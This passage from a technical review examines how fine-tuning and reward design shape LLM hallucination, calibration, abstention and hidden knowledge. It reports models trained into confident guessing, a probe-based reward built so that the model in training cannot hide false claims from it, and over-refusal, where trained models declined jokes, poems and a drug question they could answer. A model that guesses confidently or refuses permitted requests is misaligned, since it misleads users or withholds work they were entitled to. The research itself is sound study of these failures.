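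Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained four open models on about 40,000 solvable mathematics problems and told the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know. They then tested the models on word problems made unanswerable by missing or contradictory information, and on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. On the word problems, the seven-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model refused to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%.

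As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only refusals on those. The table shows refusal rates after training.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
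| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model needed a share of 30% before it refused reliably. In the other models, accuracy on solvable mathematics usually fell by a few points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 90% to 85% on school problems.

A question that nobody can answer differs from one that a particular model cannot answer. Varnholt's birthplace, for example, is on record even if a model doesn't know it. A model could learn to spot flawed questions without learning to recognize what it doesn't know, and the reward did little to prevent this because refusing a solvable problem still earned nothing. All the accuracy tests were in mathematics, so they could not show whether a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions had also started to refuse answerable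 ones.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used factual questions that do have answers. It trained models on one set and tested them on that set and three others. In one run, a right answer earned 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earned −1. In another, "I don't know" earned 0, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. With that change, the mean reward in the example of the four answers would be −0.25, so "I don't know" would become more probable. In general, it becomes more probable whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

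These are the averages for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, answering from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, "I don't know" earns −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, "I don't know" earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| SFT, with "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |

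The two reinforcement learning runs started from the same model, used the same questions, and trained on the model's own samples. They differed only in the reward for abstaining, yet the model that always guessed gave three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious one. This strongly supports Kalai and colleagues, and it agrees with Kang and colleagues' experiment with two reward schemes (section 2). The cautious model gave almost as many right answers as the untrained one, so most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. But its share of right answers was 5.7 points lower than that of the model that always guessed.

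Encouraging guesses does not always increase the number of false answers. When Llama was given retrieved documents, the first reward eliminated its "I don't know" answers but still lowered its share of wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, because its share of right answers rose by 14.5 points.

Developers can also choose how cautious the model becomes. On the training benchmark, again with documents, Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5. Abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, while wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off in other models, though the larger ones lost less accuracy. If the model abstains on every question, all answers in a group earn the same reward and the model stops learning, which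 is the danger named in the title of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026).

A fixed reward trains a model for one threshold, whereas Kalai and colleagues want models that follow whatever threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt to train such a model produced one that behaved the same at every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*) attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If half of a group's answers are right and half are wrong, the advantages are 1 and −1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9, so the model cannot learn the difference. They removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable.

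Their model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did respond to the threshold. When the prompt required 90% accuracy instead of 10%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%.

The method worked much less well on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which the model could answer only about 5%. The trained model's accuracy fell short of the requested level by 38 points on average, compared with 39 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It answered fewer questions than the ordinary model, but its answers were hardly more reliable. This is a poor result, because a model that knows so little should almost always abstain on questions like the one about Varnholt.

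Other recent methods set the reward separately for each question. *CalibraRL* (2026) bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right. This reduced average calibration error by 30.8% in models that answer using search. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives an additional reward when a model declines an unanswerable question and correctly explains what is missing.

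### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can give its best answer and state how sure it is. Damani and colleagues train for this with the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence that the model states. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

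$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. Its value is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing its likeliest answer. A model that names Graz with an honest 50% expects 0.25. If it claims 98%, it expects only 0.02, and if it names Vienna with an honest 30%, it expects 0.09.

Damani and colleagues compared this reward with the ordinary one by training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that came with ten paragraphs of text. They had sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs.

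| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training reduced calibration error on the task it trained on because accuracy rose, much as in the self-distillation experiments in section 4. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. The confidence reward improved calibration in both cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

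All these rewards require a reference answer to check against, which long texts such as biographies rarely have. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, based the reward on the model's internal activity instead. Goodfire trained probes, which are small classifiers that read this activity, to detect false claims in long answers from Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. A stronger model with web search supplied the labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma wrote a correction or a retraction, and two further probes scored it to produce the reward. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could not raise its score by changing its internal activity to hide false claims.

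On 999 test prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. About 12.5 points came from correcting individual claims, and 35 points came from the effect of those corrections on the rest of the answer. The untrained model also benefited substantially from having corrections in its text. The result shows that a model's internal activity contains enough information to reward caution, but most of the improvement depended on running the probes while the model was in use.

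### How often frontier models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}},$$

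which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

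The GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The figures for Opus and for Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The figure for Fable is calculated from two scores on the benchmark's leaderboard. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong, out of the 21% it did not get right.

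The rate can make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is in use. Fable guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly, but it gave only about 12 false answers per 100 questions overall. A low rate also does not require much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B has one and is tiny by current standards.

The published scores do not show which training choice explains the spread. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's improvement to fewer hallucinations but does not trace the reduction to anything in its training. Google may have penalised wrong answers, fitted the targets to what the model knew, or done something else. Factors other than training also matter, since Carbon's rate differed between medium and high effort.

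At least one prominent test now discourages guessing. In the latest version of its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Under these weights, a model that gets half of the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest would raise its expected score by answering one more question only if it were more than two-thirds sure of the answer.

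### Guessing without a reward

Defenders of the other explanations can reply that models also learn to guess from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no reward. Wei and colleagues' own results support this reply. SFT on the correct answers raised Llama's share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%, a larger increase than the reward that favoured guessing produced. Of those 22.1 percentage points, 14.8 correspond to the disappearance of "I don't know" answers and 7.3 to a loss of right answers.

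The targets were bare answers, so that loss may have occurred because the model learned to reply without reasoning first. Its accuracy on school mathematics, which was not part of the training, fell from 83.0% to 16.3%.

The other supervised run is better evidence. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" where none was right. Training on these targets gave 33.5% wrong answers, compared with 75.2% for the unchanged targets. In this experiment, changing the targets under the same training loss therefore made about as much difference (41.7 points) as changing the reward on the model's own samples (42.8 points).

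Kalai and colleagues could answer that the supervised loss is also a score, and that it gives no credit for "I don't know" when no target contains those words. That is true, but it brings their view very close to Gao's, because the score then depends on what the target writers knew and wrote. Kalai and colleagues' explanation adds most where developers score the model's own samples.

Rewards for guessing also poorly explain the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues found in supervised training (section 3). A penalty for wrong answers would at best teach a model to stay silent about the facts it had forgotten.

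## Does the model still know the truth when it answers wrongly after training?

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model has lost the fact, still stores it but no longer produces it, or never had it, but the three cases have different implications for honesty. A model that has lost the fact is sincerely mistaken. If the model still stores the fact, training has changed what it reports. If it never had the fact, it should have said "I don't know". The guessing view (section 2) and the forgetting view (section 3) make different predictions about each case.

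| The fact after training | What is wrong with the answer | Guessing view | Forgetting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still stored, but the model says something else | It does not report what the model stores | Common, because the model has learned to answer without using the fact | Rare, because a lost answer means a lost fact |
| Gone | The model is sincerely mistaken | Rare, because a new habit leaves stored facts alone | Common, especially for facts that resemble the new ones |
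| Never stored | It should have been "I don't know" | More confident guesses than before training | No change, because there was nothing to lose |

These are the predictions of each view in its strictest form. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may damage a model's access to a fact without erasing the fact, so evidence for the first row would not refute their view.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

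Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks answers. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong one $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be any method of scoring answers with the model. Then

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activity gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

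The three output scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe (section 5) trained on other questions.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" score five, and the probe all eight.

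The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question from each of three models. On average, $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

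Given this result, some of the "unknown" facts in the section 3 experiments may have been in the model all along. The researchers called a fact unknown if the model never produced it in 170 answers.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for stored facts without examining the models' internals, so they could include commercial systems. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the passage, or answer a question placed after it, in more than half of its gradable attempts. They counted a fact as known if the model passed four separate questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where a band first played, and two in reverse, such as which band first played at a certain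 club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that reasoning mostly helped them find stored facts.

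Gemini 3 Pro had trouble recalling obscure facts more often than it lacked them. For the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, it encoded 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, it encoded 99.5% and directly recalled 84.6% of those.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact needs to pass only one test to count as encoded but all four to count as known. Neither study compared a model before and after fine-tuning, so while they show that models often give wrong answers about facts they have stored, they don't show that training on unfamiliar targets causes this.

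### The same model before and after fine-tuning

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. On one set of facts, its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but it barely changed when they turned the same facts into multiple-choice questions.

They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before training but not after. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the answer's format or length. For example, the model might begin with the right answer but then add an explanation, so a scoring program that requires an exact match would reject it. When they showed the model four examples first, it answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

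Most of this apparent forgetting was therefore neither ignorance nor dishonesty. A mismatch between training and test formats probably explains little of the loss in section 3, where both sets of questions had the same short format. But it could distort the results of any study that trains a model on one kind of answer and scores it on another.

Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss with ordinary Wikipedia text. Self-distillation on that text, of the kind described in section 3, raised trivia accuracy from 44.0% to 51.6%. Training the model to predict the same text in the usual way lowered accuracy to 32.9%.

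A stronger test is whether a model can recover lost facts without being taught them again. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2, an open model with one billion parameters, on new facts and tracked its recall of old facts that had different answers. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It recovered with further training when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, even though the training data never repeated an old fact, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers.

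Palit and colleagues then edited the trained weights by splitting the change to each weight matrix into separate directions and removing the largest. This brought back most of the old facts in both runs, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A slower decline remained, which they attribute to individual facts eroding.

This is the best evidence for the first row of the table, at least early in training. Learning the new facts had pushed the model's answers to all the old questions towards the new answers, but this interference left the old facts in place. The result gives little support to the guessing view, because the model had not learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

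Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far their model's representations of real places moved as it learned invented ones, using 1 minus the cosine similarity to the original. This drift reached about 5% early in every run. It then rose to about 11% when the new places had realistic names, but stayed near 5% with random identifiers or self-distillation. They interpret the extra drift as a sign of interference. But OLMo's facts survived a large common shift, so drift alone cannot show whether a fact is lost or only hidden.

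Evidence from two other studies is mixed. *MoRFI* (2026) identified internal features that changed as the share of unknown facts in the training data grew. Adjusting those features recovered facts the model had stopped giving, and a model trained only on known facts could also give 72% to 87% of them. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model lost 24 of the 43 identifiers for biological terms that it had given correctly before fine-tuning. A measure of its latent knowledge did not predict which ones it lost, though 43 cases are too few to rule out a connection.

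### Ignoring the name in the question

A model can also stop producing a stored fact because it attends too little to the question's subject. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how training can cause this. Suppose a training example asks for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor. The model has stored little about him, but the word "occupation" alone makes "actor" a likely answer, so training shifts attention from his name to that word. The model then attends less to the name in other questions about occupations, even when it has stored that person's occupation.

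They prove this for a transformer with one layer. In that model, the strength with which it stores answer $a$ for subject $s$ is

$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^{\top} W_V\, \phi(s),$$

where $r$ is the kind of fact, $\phi$ turns a token into a vector, and the matrix $W_V$ holds the stored associations. The model can give a wrong answer once its attention to the name falls to $d/S(s,r,a)$ or below, where $d$ is a constant. If $d$ is 0.2, a fact with a strength of 2 survives until attention drops to 0.1, but one with a strength of 0.5 is already lost at 0.4. The proof leaves $W_V$ unchanged, so the weights still contain every fact that the model gets wrong.

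To test this in a real model, Ghosal and colleagues made two training sets, one with questions about well-known subjects and the other with questions about obscure ones. The only answers in both were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", in the same proportions. They tested the models on questions with different answers, so guessing a common training answer could not help. The model trained on well-known subjects was 44.5% accurate. The model trained on obscure subjects was 37.4% accurate and also attended less to the names. The two did about equally well on the best-known fifth of the test questions, which fits the prediction that strongly stored facts are harder to suppress.

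KnownPatch, Dang and colleagues' remedy from section 3, ends training on unknown facts with a small batch of known ones. When that batch made up 20% of the data, the model did almost as well on facts it already knew as a model trained only on known facts. Even a 5% batch worked much better than training on the same examples in random order. The people in the test were not in the batch, so the model must still have had the facts about them stored.

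But Dang and colleagues normally trained for only three epochs, and used 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the unknown facts. If forgetting causes the damage, the damage grows as a model stores new facts, so KnownPatch may have worked because little forgetting had happened yet.

Another of their results is hard to explain by attention alone. Penalizing changes in the attention layers (section 3) improved accuracy on a set of real-world questions, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further.

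### When there was never a fact to recall

For questions that a model could never answer, *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal signal of unfamiliarity described in section 2 survived training. The researchers trained a Llama chat model on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, after which it was much worse at declining questions that have no answer. Before this training, they had fitted a probe to tell answerable from unanswerable questions by the model's internal activity. The same probe still worked well afterwards. Just 60 steps of training on examples that included refusals restored much of the lost behaviour.

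Shi, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise such questions but had stopped showing this in its answers. Their conclusion and the loss of refusals when targets contain unknown claims (section 7) both fit the guessing view's description of the third row of the table. However, they tested their probe on questions with false premises, and noticing a flaw in a question is different from noticing that one has no information about a real botanist.

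*SEAT* (2025) reports the opposite result for a model trained on invented facts. Before training, the model's internal representations of familiar facts were clearly separate from those of fictitious ones. Afterwards they were not, and the model gave assertive answers to questions it would previously have declined. The training data may explain the disagreement. HotpotQA's questions are about real subjects, many of which the model had probably seen before, whereas learning about subjects that do not exist could teach a model to treat any new name as familiar. In that case, training on unknown facts would damage the model's internal signal of what is familiar as well as its habit of acting on that signal.

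### What a probe can show

Much of this evidence depends on probes, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises further criticisms, including that probes can score well by picking up superficial cues.

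On the Volvo question, for example, a probe might rank "Volvo Buses" first because the question contains the word "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using a linear probe, training it on other questions and making it compare many answers to the same question. Comparing many answers also matters because a model can detect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Still, their training questions covered the same four kinds of fact as the test questions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question with the subtitle "Mostly Not".

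If only a researcher's classifier can extract a fact, that is weak evidence that the model believes the fact and is hiding it. The evidence is stronger when the model itself produces the fact after some reasoning, a few examples or a small edit to its weights. Even then, the failure may be closer to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, a comparison Calderon and colleagues make. Someone who says the wrong name in that state isn't lying, but they should sound unsure. A model that states a wrong answer flatly has failed to be honest about its confidence.

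### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies tested lost facts, missing facts and invented subjects together in one model. An experiment could do so as follows.

1. Start with a chat model that already declines many questions it cannot answer. Otherwise, a new habit of guessing would not show.
2. Collect facts that it recalls reliably and facts that it does not store. To count as not stored, a fact should also fail Calderon and colleagues' test with the original passage. Add questions about invented people with realistic names, and pick their "right" answers at random.
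3. Fit one probe to rank answers and another to tell familiar from unfamiliar subjects.
4. Train separate copies of the model on known facts, on unknown facts, and on the same unknown questions with "I don't know" as the answer. Keep the test questions out of all three sets.
5. At several points in training, ask each copy all three groups of questions and let it decline. Apply the original probes and also refit them, because an old probe can fail when all the representations have merely shifted together.

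If the guessing view is right, the copy trained on unknown facts will confidently answer more of the questions about missing facts and invented people. On the known facts, the probe will still rank the right answers first, even where the model now answers wrongly. If the forgetting view is right, the model will answer wrongly on known facts and the refitted probe will no longer rank the right answers first, but the model will decline questions about missing facts and invented people as often as before. Both effects could occur, perhaps at different stages of training, and the results would show how much each contributes.

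The invented people also serve to check the probe. The model cannot have stored answers that the researchers chose at random, so the probe should rank the "right" answer above a wrong one only about half the time. If it does better, it is responding to cues in the wording, and its results on real facts are suspect too.

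## Do human-written answers do less harm when fitted to what the model knows?

A developer can leave a human-written answer as it is, delete the parts the model cannot recall, mark those parts as unknown, or replace the whole answer with one from the model. Experiments suggest that fitting answers to the model's knowledge reduces false claims, but that much of the benefit comes from teaching the model to decline to answer.

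For Ilse Varnholt, about whom the model can recall only that she studied mosses, the four treatments could give these targets:

| Treatment | Target | Claims the model cannot recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | "Varnholt studied mosses, collected plants in the Faroe Islands, taught in Uppsala and died in 1931." | 3 of 4 |
| Delete | "Varnholt studied mosses." | 0 of 1 |
| Replace | "Varnholt studied mosses and died in 1918." | 1 of 2 |
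| Mark | "Varnholt studied mosses. I don't know where she worked or when she died." | 0 of 1 |

Deleting claims and marking them both bring the knowledge distance to zero, but only marking shows the model how to admit a gap. In practice the two overlap, because developers usually substitute a refusal when deletion leaves too little to answer the question. A method that deletes claims therefore also adds examples of "I don't know".

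### Testing what a model can recall

Becker and colleagues delete claims the model doesn't know, using a procedure called Recall Rewrite. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, performs every step except answering the test questions.

1. GPT-5 mini splits the human answer into single claims. It always keeps those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that make sense without the rest of the conversation.
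3. The pre-trained model answers each question twice, with some randomness.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it writes a refusal instead.

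If $e_j$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of supporting and contradicting answers to question $j$, a claim is known when

$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2.$$

The first condition guards against questions that give the answer away, and the second allows for questions so open that several answers are right.

One human answer correctly said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The claim was deleted because all ten of the model's answers said 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. The test also wrongly rejected the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the model answered three questions with the wrong city. A nearly identical claim passed because its questions happened to mention the previous capital.

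Becker and colleagues applied the procedure to 3,467 Open Assistant answers for Qwen 3 4B. The procedure removed the factual claims that the model did not know, which were a fifth of the total (section 1), and turned 302 answers into refusals. The other answers changed little. Half kept at least 97% of their length, and more than a third lost no claims.

### A filter based on confidence

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, estimate what a model knows from its probabilities, without asking it any questions. Their method is called UNIT. For each token $x$ in a claim, they list the tokens the model considers likeliest at that point. A second model then picks out the set $M(x)$ of tokens that would keep the claim's meaning and the set $K(x)$ of those that would contradict it. The uncertainty of a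 claim $C$ is

$$u(C) = 1 - \prod_{x \in C} \frac{P(M(x))}{P(M(x)) + P(K(x))},$$

where $P$ is the total probability of the tokens in a set.

Suppose the list for Varnholt's year of death assigns 3% to 1931 and 27% in total to other years. The fraction is 3/30, or 0.1. If the model is certain of the rest of the claim, the claim's uncertainty is 0.9. Odd phrasing doesn't necessarily raise the score, because the formula ignores alternatives that neither keep nor contradict the meaning. UNIT is therefore meant to measure knowledge distance rather than text distance, although Becker and colleagues object that its score still depends on a claim's phrasing and position.

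Wu and colleagues treat the most uncertain quarter of all claims in a dataset as unknown and remove them, so they remove the same share whether the model knows nearly all of the claims or hardly any.

To test the effect of deleting uncertain claims, Wu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on long human answers full of specialist detail. As they raised this data's share of the training set from 10% to 100%, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. When they deleted the uncertain claims first, adding more of the data made the model more accurate.

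An AI judge also rated the answers less helpful after deletion. But Wu and colleagues had told the judge to ignore whether the answers were correct, so part of the drop may have come from removing invented details.

### Fewer false claims and many more refusals

Becker and colleagues compared three of the treatments by training Qwen 3 4B on the same questions with different answers. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

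| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| The model's own, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Human, after deletion by UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Human, after Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Both forms of deletion helped, but replacing the human answers with the model's own, as Lin and colleagues do for factual questions, did not. Recall Rewrite gave the highest accuracy, but the model refused half of the requests and produced about half as many true claims.

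The FActScore of 76.4 greatly exaggerates the improvement because refusals count as fully supported (section 1). If a model refuses a share $r$ of the requests and its answers score $s$ on average, then

$$\text{FActScore} = 100\,r + (1-r)\,s.$$

If the model trained on unchanged answers had refused to answer about a random 252 of the 500 people, its score would have risen from 34 to about 67 without the model learning anything about what it knows.

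The share of supported claims excludes refusals, so the two models' shares cover different sets of people. On the 248 people both models wrote about, the model trained on the unchanged answers averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so 49% were true. The model trained with Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, or 56% true. Of the 20-point rise in the table, about 12 points therefore come from declining to write about harder people, and about 8 from better answers about the same people.

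Those refusals were mostly well placed. The published totals imply that only 22% of the claims made by the model trained on unchanged answers were true for the people whom only the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe. When asked about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, the model trained on unchanged answers invented a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision, while the Recall Rewrite model responded that it had insufficient information. The refusals inflate the accuracy score, but they are also the main improvement in honesty.

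How often the model refuses depends heavily on the number of refusal examples in its training set. When Becker and colleagues cut these from 302 to 100, the model declined to answer about only 66 people, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, slightly below UNIT's result. Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT therefore seems to come largely from its refusal examples.

Some of those examples were mistakes. GPT-5 mini refused to answer a logic puzzle about pizza even though it had removed no claims from the original answer, and it refused many programming questions. The trained model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems. On questions about a wider range of subjects, it declined to describe the drug Lovenox, although the model trained on unchanged answers had made 21 claims about it, all true.

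### How much unknown content is too much?

The closest thing to a measured answer comes from a test in which Becker and colleagues varied only the claims in the training answers. Every run used the same 1,777 questions with answers and the same 302 with refusals. The researchers changed what share of the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers were known to the model. These are the results on the 500 biographies:

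| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Nearly all of the harm had happened by the halfway point. If accuracy had fallen in a straight line, as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments (section 3), the middle figure would have been about 45%. Refusals dropped sharply in the same way, although the training sets contained the same number of refusal examples. The pattern was similar in a second test on a wider range of subjects, where 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0% of claims were supported.

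The way Becker and colleagues built the training sets may explain the sudden drop. From each answer, they kept the largest random selection of claims with the target share of known ones. If an answer contained eight known claims and two unknown ones, the 100% version would keep the eight known claims, the 50% version would keep two of each, and the 0% version would keep only the two unknown claims. The last two versions would therefore contain the same unknown claims. Since most answers had more known claims than unknown ones, the number of unknown claims probably changed little between 50% and 0%. That number kept rising in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, so the two results may be compatible if the harm depends on the number of unknown claims in the training data rather than their share.

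The refusal examples also complicate the test. In the first run, the model was trained on answers made of claims it knew and on refusals where it knew too little, so it could learn when to refuse. The other two runs added confident statements of facts it did not know, which contradicted that pattern. Similarly, in Kang and colleagues' control experiment (section 2), a model trained on "I don't know" answers placed without regard to its knowledge did not learn when to use them. The unknown claims may therefore have done much of their harm by preventing the model from learning when to refuse. UNIT's model, trained on very few refusals, almost never declined to answer even after the uncertain claims were removed.

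As in the main comparison, the 214 refusals also raise the supported share in the first run by leaving out harder people. Differences in biography length are a less likely explanation, because the first and last runs had answers of similar length but very different accuracy. The calculated averages for the three runs are about 18, 22 and 19 claims per answer.

Even so, the unknown claims cannot be the only influence on accuracy. The model trained on the unchanged Open Assistant answers, in which about 80% of claims were known, had a supported share of 36.0%, lower than the 39.1% from the controlled test's run with no known claims. That test used smaller training sets that included refusals, so only the differences within it are informative.

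The experiment had no run between 0% and 50% unknown claims, which is the most practical range because about 20% of the claims in ordinary human answers are unknown to this model. A related experiment with 100 refusal examples suggests that the strictness of the recall test matters too. About 43% of the model's claims were supported with the two loosest versions of the test, compared with 49.8% with the strictest, which required both answers to support the claim on at least three of the five questions. Training on facts that a model recalls only sometimes may therefore also do some harm, though the strictest test also made the training answers shorter.

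The refusals are the most informative result for deciding between the explanations. Forgetting could explain why a model makes more mistakes about people it knew, but not why it stops refusing to write about people it never knew. A habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer explains this directly.

### Claims the model believes and claims that are true

The same question arises when the training answers come from the model. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, compared true text with text that a model judges to be true. They took Wikipedia's introductions to about 7,000 people and had the model write its own biographies of the same people. They split both into single claims and filtered them in different ways:

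- An external filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported.
- An internal filter kept the claims that a probe of the model's internal activity (section 5) predicted to be true.
- A random filter kept claims without regard to truth.

Another model then joined the remaining claims into paragraphs. Because short answers tend to be more accurate, Newman and colleagues kept the same number of claims in each version. If none survived the filter, the target became a refusal. These are the results for Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, on biographies of other people:

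| Training text | Share of claims supported | Refusals | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 1% | 63 |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 27% | 10 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 32% | 11 |
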